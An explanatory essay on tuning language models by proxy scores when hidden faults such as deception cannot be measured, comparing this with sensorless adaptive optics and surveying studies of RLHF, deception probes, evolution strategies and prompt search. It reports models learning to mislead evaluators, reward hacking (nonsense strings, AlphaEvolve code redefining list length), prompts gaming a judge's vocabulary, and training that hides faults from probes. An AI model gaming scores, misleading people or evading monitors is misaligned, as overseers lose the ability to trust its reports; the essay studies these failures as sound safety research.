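# Tuning AI systems by a proxy score when their internal failures are hidden

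## What is tuned, what is hidden and what is scored

The text a large language model produces depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After a model's first training, developers continue to tune it by training it on more examples, rewarding some answers over others, rewriting its standing instructions, or making several versions and keeping one. They use a score to judge whether a change helped, such as the share of test questions the model gets right or a grade from a second model. Some faults have no such score. For example, a model might be disposed to deceive its users, or to behave well only where it is likely to be tested. A developer who suspects such a fault can change the model and check the score again, but cannot observe the fault itself.

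Suppose a company's model answers questions about long documents, and the company suspects it of misleading people. A judge, which may be another model or a person with a few minutes, grades each answer. When the model argues confidently for a wrong answer, the company cannot tell from the grade whether the model made a mistake or tends to persuade at the expense of the truth. That tendency, if it exists, is a *hidden failure*, a fault in what a system computes or aims at that its developers cannot measure directly. The grade is a *proxy score*, an observable number used in place of the quality that developers care about. That quality, here honest and correct answers, is the *true objective*. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a procedure favours high-scoring systems or outputs over those it started from. Thousands of rounds of reward apply far more of it than keeping the better of two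 versions.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a setup close to this one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model grades highly. The language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. The study separately measured whether the answer was correct, whether a human evaluator given the story and three minutes thought it was correct, and how highly the reward model graded it. With a reward model built from general human preferences, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

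This finding has not held up well as a claim about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model had graded arguments without receiving the story. The language model had received only the opening, cut so short that some 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they gave both models the story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but restored the cuts, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and none of the human part, so their results weaken the original claim but don't refute it. It seems clear from the comparison that much the same tuning procedure can teach a model to answer correctly or fail to, depending on what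 the language model and the reward model are given.

### How a higher score can mean a worse model

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual notation. For a prompt x and an answer y, r\*(x, y) is the true objective and r̃(x, y) the proxy score. The "proxy gap" is the difference:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

A procedure that keeps the best-scoring answer uses only the ranking, so a gap between the proxy score and true quality can do harm only when the proxy ranks a worse answer above a better one. A judge that graded every answer 0.2 too high, for example, would still rank the answers correctly.

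In a small example, the score is honesty plus polish, where polish covers tone, layout and confident phrasing. The true objective is honesty alone. From any starting values, the developer can make one of two changes. Change A adds 0.1 to honesty. Change B adds 0.3 to polish and takes 0.1 from honesty.

| | Honesty (not visible) | Polish (not visible) | Score (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
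| After change A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| After change B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

A developer who could read the honesty column would choose A, but one who reads only the total chooses B, because B raises the total by 0.2 and A raises it by 0.1. Choosing B lowers honesty even though the score rises. The proxy gap in this example is the negative of polish, so B widens it from −0.4 to −0.7, while A leaves it unchanged.

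A proxy score can still pick the better option. If B had added only 0.15 to polish, its net gain would have been 0.05 and A would have won. The developer could also give honesty more weight. If honesty has weight w, A gains 0.1w and B gains 0.3 − 0.1w, so A wins whenever w is above 1.5. But to do this, the developer would have to measure honesty separately, and a developer who could do that would have little need for the total.

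The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that strong optimisation moves a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data behind the evaluator, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality. These signs vary with the judge. Human raters tend to reward an authoritative tone and neat formatting, while an AI judge's blind spots carry over to the model being tuned. Automatic checks are narrow, though they look more reliable. For example, in the programming half of their study, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests, but counted it as correct only if it passed all the tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

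### The objective in training and the objective in the model

Improving the judge solves only part of the problem, because even a score that perfectly matches the developers' wishes on every training example doesn't determine what the model learns to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished two objectives and named them. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among possible models. A trained model may itself search among possible actions for those that do well by some internal criterion, called its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, rather than something anyone wrote down.

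Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that has learned to reach doors earns exactly the same reward as one that has learned to reach red things, and further scoring in those mazes can't distinguish them. The two agents behave differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The researchers call the match between the base objective and the programmers' intentions *outer alignment*, and the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective *inner alignment*. They worry most about a model capable enough to act during training as if it shared the base objective when it does not.

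The argument is theoretical, and it does not imply that every model has a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without having a goal, and a model may likewise be a set of habits that scored well. The developer faces much the same practical difficulty either way. It is easy to paint a door blue, but far less obvious how to build the corresponding test for a model that may mislead users, because the developer would have to know what the model is responding to.

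### Why reading activations is not reading intent

Developers can record a neural network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text, and look for deception in them. A *detector* is a classifier that flags suspected misbehaviour from outputs, written reasoning or activations. A detector that works on activations is usually a *probe*. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and converts it into a probability that the model is, for instance, lying.

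The weights come from examples that someone has already labelled honest or deceptive, so setting them still depends on a judgement about the hidden quantity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another entity in order to bring about some outcome. Labelling an example deceptive in that sense requires a claim about what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Most of the available examples do not support such claims. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting on reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered with stage directions about its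 posture and steady voice, which looks more like fiction writing than lying. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was hard to persuade otherwise, so its false statement about its identity may have been sincere.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) respond by training probes to detect only knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They used up to 152,980 training transcripts from many settings. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, and one of them was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 99.5%, so activations can carry information that the text lacks. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 50%.)

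A deception probe's output is still information about what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a particular cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users, whom the model did not steer. They suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, in some sense believes that it has no hidden goal. They may well be right, but the probe would still rarely alert a developer who tested only the free tier. On a model with a planted goal of underperforming in mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 63%, and they again present evidence that the model may not have believed it had the goal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) makes the general point that a deception probe registers whether a model believes it is being honest,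 not whether its behaviour is helpful.

Simpler probes have more basic problems. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that two published deception probes often fired on harmless material, such as sarcasm, translation and an actor rehearsing lines. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on narrow data seem to respond to hedging and shorter replies, and more varied data helps. Tuning a model can also make a probe's cutoff unreliable. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to bluff on questions whose answers they could not derive. A probe fitted before training still ranked most of these questions below the derivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99 in one group of runs, but their average score had moved to the "derivable" side of the probe's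 original cutoff.

A probe's output is therefore a proxy score like the judge's grade, though it may be a much better one. Good results with a probe may also not carry over to other models. Wen and colleagues found that a probing method that was nearly perfect at spotting a deliberately planted coding fault did no better than chance on their own misleading models. One possible reason is the flaw in their set-up, because a model that never saw the relevant part of the story may have had no belief for its answer to contradict.

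### What developers do with a score, and what can happen to the fault

A developer can use a score as a training signal that directly determines how the parameters change. The developer can also use it to guide a search, producing several versions by any method and keeping the one that scores best. Or the score can be a final test, which the developer runs once on the finished model without changing anything in response. (Whether a good test is better used for training or for selection is a separate dispute.) How the score is used matters because a score that has shaped a model is weaker evidence about that model than one that has not.

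*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) contains all three uses. Its experiments on harmful requests use a probe's reading of the activations as the training signal. They then use grades on 100 test prompts to pick the best version from each training run, among those that keep 95% of the original model's general ability, and test the chosen version on a separate set of 40 prompts. The experiments on honesty, however, use the same benchmark to pick the version and to produce the main result, which probably inflates that result somewhat.

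The outcome depended on whether the researchers refitted the probe as the model changed. With a frozen probe, the training loss went to zero, but the graded harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour, so the fault was *concealed*, meaning that it was still present but the score no longer reflected it. With refitting, harmfulness fell, and in the honesty experiments the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. On that evidence the fault was at least partly *repaired*, though the word overstates some of the harmfulness results. The tuned models almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many answers were garbled.

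A fault can also be *left unchanged* while the score stays flat or rises for an unrelated reason. If a change made answers more polished without affecting their honesty, for example, the developer would see an improvement. A rising score is compatible with all three outcomes. The researchers could recognise concealment in the frozen-probe runs only because a grader could also read the text and see whether the model had complied with a harmful request. An intention to mislead isn't visible in the text, so it can't be checked this way.

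Studies of tuning by proxy differ most in how they determine the quantity that the developer in the example cannot see. A mathematical result stipulates the true objective and its relation to the score. A simulation uses a fixed model as the true objective, so researchers can query it at any time. In an experiment with a planted failure, researchers know what they tried to put in, but they can remain unsure what the model came to believe, as with the model trained to underperform in mathematics. Records from frontier models concern the systems that matter most, but for those systems nobody knows the hidden quantity. Gupta and colleagues make a related distinction between evidence of what a model does, evidence of what its behaviour leads to, and evidence of why the behaviour happens, which requires interventions and tests of rival explanations. A better score after tuning is evidence of what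 the model does, but showing that a hidden fault is gone requires evidence of why it behaves that way.

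## Iterative search by score alone, in optics and in language models

A microscope's image blurs when light passes through a thick specimen, because the tissue bends the light unevenly. Opticians call the resulting error in the shape of the light wave an *aberration*. Adaptive optics cancels it with a deformable mirror, or a similar device, that gives the wave an equal and opposite error. Some microscopes have a sensor that measures the aberration directly. In *wavefront-sensorless adaptive optics*, which uses no such sensor, the operator changes the mirror, takes an image, scores it, and works out the correction from the scores. Hampson, Antonello and colleagues, in *Adaptive optics for microscopy*, compare this to focusing by hand, moving the lens until the contrast starts to fall and then moving it back.

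This is *search by score alone*, which means improving a system by trying changes and comparing scores, without reading its internal state or using a gradient (the list of the score's slopes, one for each adjustable setting). The aberration is the hidden failure, the image-quality number is the proxy score, and an undistorted wave is the true objective. Often the sensor is missing because the most common type needs light from a small region, and a fluorescent specimen may glow throughout its depth. Operators therefore have to correct an aberration they cannot measure, and they usually succeed, within limits that researchers have worked out in some detail.

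### Correcting a distortion from three images

The operator first describes the distortion as a sum of standard shapes, or modes, each present in an unknown amount. The usual modes are Zernike polynomials, which include common optical faults such as astigmatism, coma and spherical aberration. Correcting the distortion then means finding one number for each mode.

To find the number for coma, for example, the operator takes one image with the mirror adding no coma, one with the mirror adding an amount −b, and one with +b. The scores of these images are M₀, M₋ and M₊. Near its peak the score is roughly a parabola, M(x) = M₀ + px + qx², where x is the amount of coma that the mirror adds. The two trial images determine the coefficients:

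p = (M₊ − M₋) / 2b

q = (M₊ + M₋ − 2M₀) / 2b²

A parabola that opens downwards peaks at −p/2q, so the best setting is

x\* = b(M₊ − M₋) / [2(2M₀ − M₊ − M₋)]

Suppose b is 1 and the scores are 0.412 at −1, 0.952 at 0 and 0.892 at +1. The numerator is 0.48 and the denominator is 2 × 0.60 = 1.2, so x\* = 0.4, where the fitted score is 1.000. Both trial images scored lower than the starting image, but together they gave the direction and size of the correction. The operator sets the mirror to +0.4 and moves on to the next mode.

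Correcting each mode before measuring the next takes 3N images for N modes. Measuring every mode first and then applying all the corrections together takes 2N + 1, because the modes share a single unaltered image. For ten modes, that is 21 images instead of 30. Hampson and colleagues recommend the 3N method for large aberrations. One round may not be enough, because changing one mode can shift the best setting of another. Hampson and colleagues needed three rounds to correct the image of a chloroplast 30 micrometres deep in a bean leaf. Current practice often uses more images to get a steadier fit. *Depth-adapted adaptive optics for three-photon microscopy* (2026) used five trial amounts per mode and fitted either a parabola or a bell curve.

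### Why this works, and where it fails

The method relies on three conditions. The score must peak where the distortion is zero. It must be smooth near that peak, with no other peaks close by, or three points would not locate the peak. And the distortion must not change in response to the score.

A confocal microscope meets the first condition because it has a pinhole in front of its detector. An aberration spreads the light out, so less of it passes through the pinhole, and the brightest image is the least distorted one. The same score would be useless in a wide-field microscope, where total brightness stays the same however distorted the image is, so operators there use a measure of sharpness. The third condition holds because the procedure does not make the tissue more distorted in ways that raise the score, although the tissue can drift or fade under the light.

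Each documented failure of the method comes from breaking one of these conditions or from poor measurement. The simplest cause is noise. In the example above, an error of 0.02 in M₊ moves the answer only from 0.40 to 0.43. With trial amounts of ±0.1, exact scores of 0.925, 0.952 and 0.973 would still have given 0.4, but the same error would have turned the fitted parabola upside down and given −0.24. Hampson and colleagues therefore advise a trial amount about as large as the half-width of the score's peak at half its height. A score can also respond to noise instead of the image. *Multi-scale sensorless adaptive optics* (Antonello, Barbotin and colleagues, 2020) scored images separately at four levels of detail. In one correction, the score for the finest detail curved the wrong way because it was tracking random variation in the photon count.

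The method fails on large distortions because a parabola describes only the top of the peak. Suppose the true score is a bell curve, exp(−(x − 3)²/2), so the right correction is 3. Trials at −1, 0 and +1 all fall on the curve's lower slope, where it bends upwards, and the formula gives about −0.6, which is in the wrong direction. In *Universal adaptive optics for microscopy through embedded neural network control*, Hu, Hailstone and colleagues (2023) found that the 2N + 1 method worked well on small distortions but failed completely when the distortion, measured as an average error across the wave, exceeded 2.12 radians. A neural network that estimated the distortion from the whole images, without first reducing each one to a single score, still brought an improvement.

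The score also depends on the specimen. The review *Adaptive optics for optical microscopy* explains that an image combines the structure of the object with the blur of the instrument, and only the blur carries information about the aberration. A score that rewards fine detail works on a finely detailed specimen but can mislead on a coarse one. *Image Quality in Adaptive Optics Optical Coherence Tomography of Diabetic Patients* reports no high correlation between image-quality scores for the patients' retinas and wavefront-sensor data. The sample was small and the researchers took the two recordings a few seconds apart, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the link between score and fault needs checking for each kind of instrument.

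The failure most relevant to AI developers is a change that brightens an image without sharpening it. In stimulated emission depletion (STED) microscopy, a second laser switches off the fluorescence around the focus, which sharpens the image but also dims it. Antonello and colleagues warn that maximising brightness there may undermine resolution. The score is then higher for a worse setting than for a better one, which is when a proxy gap does harm. Ordinary microscopes can have a similar problem when a bright object lies just above or below the plane of interest, because the search can raise the brightness by shifting the focus towards it. Operators prevent this by leaving defocus out of the modes that the mirror may add, which doesn't correct the score but stops the search from exploiting its flaw.

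Optics researchers check their results by adding a known distortion. Hu and colleagues first corrected the microscope's own aberrations on a sample of beads. They then used the corrector to introduce random distortions of known size, ran each method, and measured how much distortion remained. *Fully refractive adaptive optics fluorescence microscope using an optofluidic wavefront modulator* (2020) describes much the same test. Because the test measures the distortion directly, a misleadingly good score can't affect the result. However, it validates the procedure only for distortions of that type and size, and the procedure could still fail on a particular specimen. These checks also haven't made everyday practice rigorous. Zhang, Booth and Hu (2025) write in *Information-guided optimization of image-based sensorless adaptive optics methods* that most sensorless systems rely on empirical experience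 and perform below their best.

### From ten modes to billions of parameters

A microscopist can test ten or fifteen modes one at a time, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model's billions of parameters. The direct way to estimate a gradient from scores is by central differences, which means raising and lowering each parameter in turn. With 1,000 parameters, a single step takes 2,000 evaluations.

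*Simultaneous perturbation*, which James Spall introduced in 1992, takes two evaluations however many parameters there are. It moves every parameter at once by a small amount c, choosing up or down at random for each, and scores the result. Then it makes the opposite move and scores that. If Δᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the direction chosen for parameter i, and S is the score, the estimated slope for that parameter is

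gᵢ = [S(θ + cΔ) − S(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔᵢ)

A single estimate is mostly wrong because each parameter's estimated slope includes the effects of all the others. These errors cancel on average. For example, the score 3x + y has true slopes of 3 and 1. The estimate is (4, 4) if both parameters move in the same direction and (2, −2) if they move in opposite directions, and the average of the two is (3, 1).

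A one-sided version needs fewer evaluations because it makes only the forward move and compares the result with one shared score for the unaltered system. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) tested both versions on language-model agents, allowing each four attempts per round. The two-sided version solved 24 of 50 difficult problems and the one-sided version solved 23, a difference too small to show that either is better.

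*Bayesian optimisation* suits problems with only a few settings, where each evaluation takes a lot of computation. A developer might use it to choose a learning rate and the weight of a penalty when every trial means a full training run. The procedure fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for every untried combination of settings. It then tries the combination with the largest expected improvement over the best score yet. Suppose that the best score is 0.80. Combination A has a predicted score of 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and combination B has 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is about 0.011 for A and 0.031 for B, so the procedure tries B, whose predicted score is lower but much less certain. The three-point parabola method is similar but less flexible, since it also fits a curve to a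 few scores and moves to the best point on the curve. In both methods, further trials improve the estimate of the score but do not narrow the gap between the score and the true objective.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies average over many random changes at once. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) classes them as zeroth-order methods, which use the values of the score and never its gradient. Until recently, researchers doubted that such methods could tune a large language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported the first success at tuning all the parameters of a multi-billion-parameter model with evolution strategies.

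Each step of their procedure makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to every parameter, and scores each variant on the task. It then converts the scores to z-scores, so that an average variant gets zero, and moves the original model by the weighted sum of the noise:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here N is the number of variants, εᵢ is the noise added to variant i, Zᵢ is its z-score and α sets the size of the step. Each step moves the model towards variants that scored better than average and away from those that scored worse.

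On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues' method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. The best-performing reinforcement learning setting raised it by 21.4 points, even though they tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used one fixed setting for their own method.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that the method can improve a model without finding variants that beat it. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Sudoku and on Countdown and recorded what share of variants outscored their parent. Partway through training, that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving.

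The three-point parabola has the same property. Both trial images in the worked example scored below the starting image, but the difference between their scores still located the peak. In a space with billions of dimensions, random changes of a given kind all have nearly the same length, so they all lower the model's performance by about the same amount. Subtracting the average removes that shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 directions at several step sizes. Directions that did relatively well at large sizes, where every variant was worse than the parent, also tended to do relatively well at small ones. Training with smaller changes produced more variants that beat the parent but made much less progress.

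Each step produces a blend that the developer adopts without scoring it first, so the process differs from simply trying changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. Most of the movement in each step is also unrelated to the score. In a simplified model with a linear reward, Dailey and colleagues derive an expected movement of α along the gradient and a sideways movement of about α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of variants. For 7 billion parameters and 30 variants, the sideways part of a single step is about 15,000 times as large as the part along the gradient. Much of the sideways movement may be harmless, and it partly cancels over many steps. But the score does not measure it, so a developer who cares about something other than the score has reason to measure what else has changed.

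*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models kept their earlier abilities when trained on a new task. It compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Evolution strategies changed the parameters by orders of magnitude more than GRPO did, and the models lost a significant part of their earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the result rests on one model, one training task with a small training set, and one held-out benchmark, so the models may have overfitted. That objection seems fair, so the extent of the forgetting is still uncertain.

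### Does search without gradients exploit the score less?

Qiu and colleagues also directly compared GRPO and evolution strategies on *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length earned the full reward. They also tracked *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a tuned model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. They tried several weights for GRPO's optional penalty on this divergence and used no penalty with evolution strategies.

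| Method | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None seen |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, smaller noise | 0.889 | 0.274 | None seen |
| Evolution strategies, larger noise | 0.919 | 0.813 | None seen |

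With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar or higher rewards without doing so. Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that happens to raise the reward. Evolution strategies favour a region of parameter space in which most nearby variants also score well, and a model that depends on a narrow trick may have few high-scoring variants nearby. They present this explanation as a hypothesis that still lacks direct evidence.

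The result is interesting, but the evidence is thin. It covers one model and one task, with four runs per setting, and it comes from the developers of the method. They left the hacked runs out of the averages and do not say how many there were. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the comparison. The hack was also one that any reader would notice. A disposition to mislead might well be stable under small changes to the parameters, in which case the preference for robust solutions would not protect against it.

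Evidence from other kinds of evolutionary search is mixed. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to compare reinforcement learning with a search that combined and mutated written strategies, keeping the highest scorers. Reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes, in one example by a factor of 25. Qiu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but the two studies did not test the same thing, because the search here changed text and not the model's parameters.

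AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that, by contrast, reward hacks remained common for its users, even with a critique agent that checked each experiment's set-up for known loopholes. One program created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Searching without gradients therefore does not by itself prevent reward hacking. A language model that proposes the changes can write an elaborate exploit in one step, which random noise added to parameters is unlikely to do.

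### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

Developers can also search over a model's written instructions instead of changing its parameters. In evolutionary prompt search, a language model rewrites the prompt, a scorer grades the resulting answers, and the procedure builds on the best rewrites. The prompts are in readable English, so this ought to be the easiest kind of tuning to supervise.

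*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such searches in production, mostly on legal and commercial documents. In the compliance tests, each case was a contract clause. A human reviewer had decided whether it broke the rules, marked the offending words and explained the decision. The system received separate scores for its verdict, the words it quoted and its explanation. A judge model scored the explanation by comparing it with the reviewer's.

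The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. In one case it failed the system for omitting a standard phrase, even though the system had flagged the right clause and given a valid reason. During the search, the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed, which Wahi calls reasoning or rationale alignment, rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Nothing in the history of edits had pointed the optimiser towards those terms, but copying them was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects more accurately.

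The score rose substantially but the system got no better at finding defects, which fits the outcome in which the score improves and the fault remains. Wahi goes further and describes the whole gain as camouflage, but the figures don't quite establish that. Precision measures whether the system finds real defects, while the judge was grading explanations. If the judge had been failing sound explanations for their wording, the original 23.1% was too low, and some of the rise may have corrected that error. An independent grade of the explanations before and after the change would settle the matter, but Wahi reports none.

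The numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. Wahi took each pass rate from a single run and gives no figure for the precision. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and the systems are private, so others can't repeat the work. The two percentages probably come from different numbers of cases, because none of the suite sizes in the report yields both. For example, 23.1% could be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% could be 12 out of 15. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) repeats the example, citing the first paper and adding no new measurements. Wahi states there that the observations did not come from a controlled comparison.

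A held-out test, whose results are used only to evaluate the finished model and not to train it, would probably have missed this problem if the same judge had graded it. The preamble would have raised the judge's scores on new clauses as easily as on old ones. Wahi's second paper makes the general point that testing on new inputs can reveal memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. The precision figure exposed the shortcut because the copied vocabulary could not raise it.

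Two other incidents in Wahi's report involve errors outside the judge's preferences. In one, an optimiser meant to improve a judge of code quality replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the software could not read, so the software silently entered a rating of 3 out of 5 for everything. Those 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The procedure selected the placeholder as the best guide, and only a human audit caught the mistake. In the other incident, a data error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, and the optimiser introduced a new fault by removing correct tax rules from the prompt to match the labels.

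Wahi's remedy resembles the optician's decision to exclude defocus. Fixed rules limit how much a rewrite can change and reject any rewrite that alters the required output format, and a judge model's approval can't override them. Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. These rules stop known tricks, but Wahi lists no mechanical check that would have recognised the vocabulary preamble as empty, and leaves that kind of judgement to another language model.

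### Which optical conditions a language model breaks

Of the conditions that help this kind of search work in optics, smoothness near the starting point carries over best to language models. Evolution strategies could hardly work if small changes to a model's parameters had chaotic effects on its score, and Dailey and colleagues found that performance fell steadily as they made the changes larger.

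The search also depends on the score peaking where the fault is zero. In a confocal microscope, this follows from how light passes through a pinhole. No comparable law connects a judge's grade to a model's honesty, and Wahi's judge gave its best grades to a style of writing. There can also be cases where the score does not change with the fault, as with brightness in a wide-field microscope, and then even a perfect search cannot find where the fault is zero.

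The distortion in a microscope also stays the same while the operator corrects it, because the mirror reshapes the light without altering the tissue. Tuning a language model changes the system that contains the fault, so it can change the fault's form or make the model better at producing whatever output the judge rewards. Selection for high scores is enough to cause this without any intention on the model's part, and Wahi's prompt had no goals. A model that did recognise the test and behaved well because of it would break the condition more severely.

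Optical engineers also know which adjustments are safe. They have a short list of modes, understand what each one does to an image, and can exclude those that would improve the score without improving the image. A developer tuning a language model can limit the length of a prompt edit or penalise KL divergence, but neither limit separates changes that make the model more honest from changes that only make it seem more honest.

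The optician's check is just as hard to apply to language models. A known amount of coma added by a mirror affects light in the same way as an equal amount from tissue, so removing the first is good evidence that the method can remove the second. Researchers can train a known fault into a language model and try to remove it, but they have no equivalent reason to believe that a deceptive disposition that arose on its own would respond in the same way.

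## Mathematical results on when a higher score means a better system

Researchers can assume a relation between a score and true quality, then derive how tuning by that score would affect true quality. The results range from steady improvement to no improvement, depending on the assumption. Such a theorem helps a developer only if they can check its assumption without observing true quality, which is hidden.

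### Scores with independent error

The simplest assumption is that the score is the true value plus an independent error. Suppose both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on zero, with variances σ²_value and σ²_error. The developer sees a score u and wants to know the average true value of systems with that score.

The derivation starts by choosing a number b that makes the remainder, value − b·score, uncorrelated with the score. The covariance of value and score is σ²_value, because the error is independent of the value. The variance of the score is σ²_value + σ²_error. So

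b = σ²_value / (σ²_value + σ²_error)

For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score is, which leaves

E[value | score = u] = u · σ²_value / (σ²_value + σ²_error)

If the true value and the error have equal variances, a system that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the error's variance is nine times as large as the value's, the expected true value is only 0.4. Selecting for high scores favors systems with large positive errors as well as good systems, so the selected system's true value is usually lower than its score. But under these assumptions, the expected true value always rises with the score, so selecting harder still gives a better system on average.

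To use the formula, the developer must know the ratio of the two variances, but only their sum can be calculated from the scores alone. Grading the same system repeatedly shows how much the judge varies from one occasion to the next, but it does not expose a steady error, such as the same bonus for polish every time. Separating that bonus from quality requires some cases with a known true value. Independence is even harder to establish, and it fails whenever the same change raises the error and lowers the value, as in the earlier example of adding polish at the expense of honesty.

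### When the error has heavy tails

Even with independent errors, the result depends on how often extreme errors occur. Suppose the true value is Gaussian with variance 1. A system could score 10 by having a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is also Gaussian with variance 1, the first combination is about 70 billion times more likely, because one deviation of 10 is far rarer than two of 5. If the error's density instead falls off as 1/x³, the second is about 34,000 times more likely. Such an error distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

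*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for keeping only the systems that score above a cutoff, as the cutoff rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the selected systems returns to the average for all systems, though moderate selection may still help. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. An exponential tail lies between these cases. With an exponential error of mean 1 and a true value of variance 1, the gain levels off at 1.

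Developers often penalize the tuned model's KL divergence from the original model, but Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help. Suppose the score overrates one in a million of the original model's outputs by at least 1,000 points, and the tuned model produces such outputs 1% of the time. The average score rises by about 10 points or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the score instead overrates one output in a trillion by at least a million points, the tuned model can get the same rise by producing such outputs once in 100,000 outputs, at a divergence of only 0.00015. In both cases the model almost always behaves as it did before, so its true quality has barely changed. But if the score is light-tailed, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in score. In the Gaussian case, the gain is at most a multiple of the divergence's square root.

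These near-identical models with enormous scores exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence. A developer could rule out such models by capping the score, but a cap can introduce its own error. For example, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to avoid very large losses.

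A developer can at least examine the tail of the score. Kwa and colleagues sampled 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model, and the reward models' scores for these sequences looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those reward models, but the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A light-tailed score also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

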